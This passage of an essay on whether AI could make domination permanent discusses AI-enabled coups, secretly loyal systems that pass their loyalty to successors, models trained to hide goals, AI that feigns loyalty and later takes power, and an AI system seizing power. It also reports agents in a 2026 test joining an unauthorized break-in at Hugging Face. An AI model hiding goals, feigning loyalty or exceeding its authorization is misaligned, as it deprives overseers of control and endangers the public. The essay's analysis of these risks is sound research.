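| IPv4 internet addresses | yes, but incompatible | nobody | both systems still in use |
| Leaded petrol | yes | each government, at home | sales for cars ended in 2021 |
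| CFCs | once regulation looked likely | treaty members, through trade | nearly all production ended by 2010 |
| Asbestos | yes, usually dearer | each government, at home | mining continues |
| Russian gas in Europe | yes, dearer | Russia, then the EU | mostly replaced |
| American monopolies | sometimes | federal courts | two broken up, later ones left whole |

### How AI could remove the old sources of instability

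Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove all four things they think made past states unstable, if it can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person.

Foreign intervention would end if one government ruled the world. The claim is only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. Death would also matter less, because AI systems do not age, and copies kept in many places would survive an accident or assassination.

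Technological change has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more useful, and printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once society had invented every major technology. It might end sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker faction catch up.

A regime with machines that reliably obeyed it would not need the human supporters whose defection brings governments down. If its forces were also far stronger than the population, no other internal rebellion could succeed.

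The regime would still have to keep its own goals intact, and storing several copies of its instructions would make part of that easy. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the regime follows the majority of three copies, the majority will be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. This assumes that errors are independent. Extra copies would not protect against a design flaw they all shared, because they would all fail together.

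Learning is harder to guard against than damage, because an AI system working in the world has to absorb new facts, which might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly restoring systems to an earlier, tested state and having unchanged copies supervise the experienced ones. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means. A regime that still feared change could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

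Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate unwanted drift, though they say they cannot rule out every source of it. Their argument covers only aligned AI, which reliably pursues the goals people set for it, and not a takeover by misaligned AI. It also assumes a regime that already dominates the world, and they say much less about whether one will arise.

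### Labour and taxes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they need them. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly to get skilled workers and motivated soldiers. US workers have received around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits.

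The nearest historical precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, so ordinary people have less influence over it.

Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year, and sharing power would cost him 20. If a general strike would cut his income by 60, he does better to share power. If people's work brings in only 5, a strike costs him less than sharing power would, so he can let it continue indefinitely.

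The evidence on rentier states is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, ministries and oil rigs. Every rentier state so far has needed people, so these cases are weak evidence about a state that could do without them.

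Workers' bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace as well as how much they produce. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simple model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. While wages are rising, the people who do the remaining work could have a lot of power, as skilled black workers did in South Africa. But there might be few of them, and they could bargain only for themselves.

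Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would protect living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would give the state economic leverage over its citizens while citizens were losing their leverage over the state. Citizens could still vote out a government that abused this leverage, provided that the people or machines that enforce its orders complied with the result.

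### Soldiers and police

Today even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need and let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

A head of state might push for military robots that put his commands above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly make a system loyal to him and have it build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which could end up controlling the army's weapons. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons or hack the army's existing robots. They would not need to control every unit, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so a secret loyalty is at least technically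 possible.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI system would also remove the differences between individuals. Suppose a ruler orders twenty battalions to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 percent, and one refusal may encourage others. If all twenty battalions are made up of copies of the same system and receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal stays near 10 percent.

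Uniformity could also protect the public. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to follow the law, and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. A machine built never to fire on peaceful crowds would be more dependable than the officials in Leipzig, who decided only that evening to hold back. But lawmakers and engineers would have to build in this restriction years in advance, and later rulers would have a strong incentive to remove it.

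AI would also make it cheaper to watch people. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, having one such system watch one person day and night would have cost $87,600 a year, and a hundredfold fall in price would reduce that to $876. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Rulers in 1989 could not tell how many people secretly opposed them. A government that could read everyone's messages and draw good inferences from them might learn how many people opposed it before the opposition did.

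Some current AI systems break their operators' rules together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the unauthorized attack. This is poor evidence that AI soldiers would defect to protect people from a ruler. The agents were not refusing to hurt anyone or siding with people under somebody's rule, and an army that ignores its orders can be as dangerous to civilians as one that follows them.

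### Succession

Caplan thinks succession was the main source of change in the Soviet Union and China. This seems to conflict with Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would give the average dictator only four more years, but that estimate is for dictators who still face coups and revolts, which AI might also prevent.

Suppose a dictator has an 8 percent chance of being overthrown each year and a 4 percent chance of dying. If these chances stay constant, his average time in power is 1 divided by their sum, or 8.3 years. Removing the risk of death raises it to 12.5 years. Cutting the chance of overthrow to 0.1 percent while he remains mortal raises it to 24 years. Doing both raises it to 1,000 years. An estimate of the effect of ending ageing alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a regime would last if it had also automated its army.

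MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy would care about its own happiness and power, so the copies might get along as badly as Stalin and his colleagues did. Purpose-built AI would be a safer choice for Stalin if he could be sure it had no personal ambitions.

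### Outside powers and the spread of AI

Outside powers contributed to many of the reversals. Davidson and colleagues accept that they could do so again, because if coup leaders controlled only one country, other states could stop them from holding it forever. That might not happen if states signed treaties not to interfere with one another and had AI enforce them, or if one country got so far ahead in AI that it dominated the rest.

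Whether other states could keep up depends on how fast AI spreads. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Companies have released AI models that anyone can download, and these have usually matched the best private models within about a year. But the same delay matters more when progress is faster. If capability by some measure doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half as much. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, that rival has one sixty-fourth as much.

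A copy of a model is of limited use without the chips to run it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A poor country with the same model and a thousandth of the chips could run a thousandth as many copies.

Even a strong rival to the dominant power may prefer peace to helping the dominated group. Native nations in eastern North America lost their last major ally in 1814, when Britain was still the world's leading naval power but no longer wanted to fight the United States. If a single regime governed the whole world, there would be no outside power to help.

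### Moral change among rulers

British voters helped end slavery although most of them had never been slaves. People under an AI-backed regime might hope for a similar change of heart, but fewer people would have the power to act on one. British abolitionists could win over voters, ministers and members of Parliament, whereas if one person directed all the machines, only that person's opinion would count.

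MacAskill describes several ways technology could also make opinions harder to change. Rulers might live indefinitely, so no younger generation with different views would replace them. They might design the AI systems, and eventually the children, that came after them. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. People in such a society might not resent their ruler, because he would have designed them to approve of him.

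None of this is inevitable. Finnveden and colleagues note that people could make an institution stable against everything except democratic votes or moral reflection, and that some such stability might be needed to stop anyone from imposing bad values forever. AI could also make societies so rich that rulers would lose little by being generous. But a ruler who refuses to share power even when he would lose almost nothing is hard to bargain with, because his subjects have little to offer him or threaten him with.

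### When AI is a technology rather than a ruler

In the scenarios discussed so far, someone uses AI to rule, or an AI system rules for itself. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about a slower process in which nobody seizes power. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and governments do the same to keep up with other states. People gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, even if each system does what its owner asks.

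Reversing dependence on an AI system would require a substitute, as ending the use of leaded petrol and Europe's reliance on Russian gas did. A bank or ministry could switch to another company's AI. This would give it a choice of supplier again, much as American gas did for Europe, but it would still depend on AI. It could also go back to using people, but people with the right skills could become scarcer with time. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to replace. A hospital that wanted human radiologists again after twenty years would have to wait for a new generation to train, with few experienced doctors left to teach them. Sweden's change to driving on the right suggests that the cost of switching can rise for decades if the switch is delayed.

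A national government could order banks and hospitals to keep people in charge, as long as officials could still enforce the order without AI, but it could not bind other countries. National asbestos bans have the same limit, but a country that gives up asbestos loses little, while one that restricts AI might fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules are a more hopeful model, but they worked because members could shut non-members out of a valuable market. Countries that had given up the most productive AI might not have the more valuable market.

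Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can still take decisions back from AI if they keep the right to decide, alternatives to it, and institutions able to change the arrangement. But technological lock-in can merge with domination. If a government runs its tax office, courts and police through AI, whoever controls those systems may be able to block an order to replace them.

### The order in which the conditions might disappear

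The conditions for reversal would not all vanish on the day that somebody built capable AI. Each depends on a different development:

| Condition | What would have to happen before it disappeared |
|---|---|
| Dependence on labour and taxes | machines do nearly all work, including building and repairing machines |
| Defection | machines replace most soldiers and police, and the officials who direct them |
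| Death of rulers | rulers stop ageing, or AI that keeps their goals succeeds them |
| Outside power | one state or alliance outstrips all others, or they agree not to interfere |
| Moral change | rulers fix their own values, or give AI orders they cannot take back |
| Substitutes and a higher authority | people lose the skills to do without AI, and no government can order a change |

If a ruler automated his police and soldiers while factories, farms and power stations still needed people, his subjects could no longer hope for a mutiny, but they could still strike. South Africa's apartheid government had loyal forces but could not replace its workforce, and it negotiated. If machines took over civilian work first, a strike would achieve little, but human soldiers could still refuse to fire on their unemployed neighbours. His subjects would be in the position of the Cherokee, whose labour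 Georgia did not need, only once machines did both kinds of work and no outside power would help.

The order in which these conditions would disappear is hard to predict. Armies may adopt robots early because they fear other armies, or late because mistakes are so dangerous. Surveillance needs fewer robots than farming does, so governments may be able to prevent strikes before they can do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses can reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend some of its profits on lobbying against laws that would protect them.

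### What might still limit an AI-backed regime

People still run the industries that AI depends on. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and they rely on machines from a single Dutch supplier. Engineers and technicians build and repair the power stations and data centres. An AI system that seized power today would lose its hardware as the chips wore out and nobody replaced them.

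This dependence would give people some leverage, but perhaps not for long. Existing chips would keep working for years, which might be enough time to build robots that could make more. The workers would also face the collective action problem. Most people in occupied France kept working for the Germans because they needed wages and food, and an AI-backed regime could offer the same bargain to chip engineers.

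AI systems from different companies or countries might also have conflicting goals, and their rivalry could give people an opening, as the war between France, Spain and Britain did in Saint-Domingue. But people fight partly because they cannot trust one another to keep agreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise, and MacAskill thinks that two countries could inspect each other's military systems to confirm that those systems would obey a treaty. If such methods work, AI systems might divide power among themselves more peacefully than European empires did, leaving humans fewer conflicts to exploit.

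A regime could also fail to align its successors. An AI ruler that wanted to build a more capable system would face the same problem as its human designers, which is making sure the new system shares its builder's goals. It might avoid the risk by never building one, but only if no competitor did. Human rulers run this risk too. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders could rely on AI that only pretended to be loyal and later took power for itself.

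Such a failure would end the regime but might not free anyone. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, expecting men with no family nearby to be loyal. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, took the throne, but most Egyptians gained no more say in who ruled them.

### What analogies can support

Writers who warn about AI often cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men started wars that overthrew empires of millions. The comparison supports the claim that a small group with certain advantages can take control of a much larger society, but it does so less well if the advantages were not mainly Spanish. Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of native allies, and smallpox killed many of his enemies. Listing only successful conquests also repeats the mistake Geddes described, choosing cases by their outcome.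 It leaves out failures such as Italy's defeat in 1896 by Ethiopia, which Italy had expected to conquer.

The conquests are even weaker evidence about whether domination is permanent. Spain lost most of its American empire in the 1820s, though mainly to the descendants of its own settlers, who gained far more from independence than the conquered peoples did.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a closer analogy, comparing a future human culture to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new ways to make and share art but little influence over the countries around them. The analogy shows how a people can survive and even flourish without regaining control. But Indigenous nations recovered land and powers partly by appealing to laws and moral principles that settlers already professed. Nobody knows whether AI systems with goals of their own would respond to such appeals.

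The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that anyone could make a society permanent. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which Finnveden and colleagues quote, he imagines a civilization of copied human minds running fast enough to experience a thousand years for every calendar year. He doubts that anyone could promise that such a society would stay stable for the tens of thousands of years it would experience in a few calendar decades.

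MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible even though everything has changed in the past. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The analogy holds only if something slows history as friction slows the ball. He suggests technologies that would stop rulers from dying, being surprised or facing revolt. He is not certain that they will arrive, and he expects this century to settle only about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be.

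Hanson's doubt is reasonable for claims about millions of years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to average less than 1 in 1.4 million. No institution's record could support such a figure, and Finnveden and colleagues rely instead on arguments about what AI could do. But a regime could last much less than a million years and still outlast everyone who lived under its early rulers. If it had a 1 in 500 chance of falling each year, about 85 percent of the people born under it who lived to 80 would die under it.
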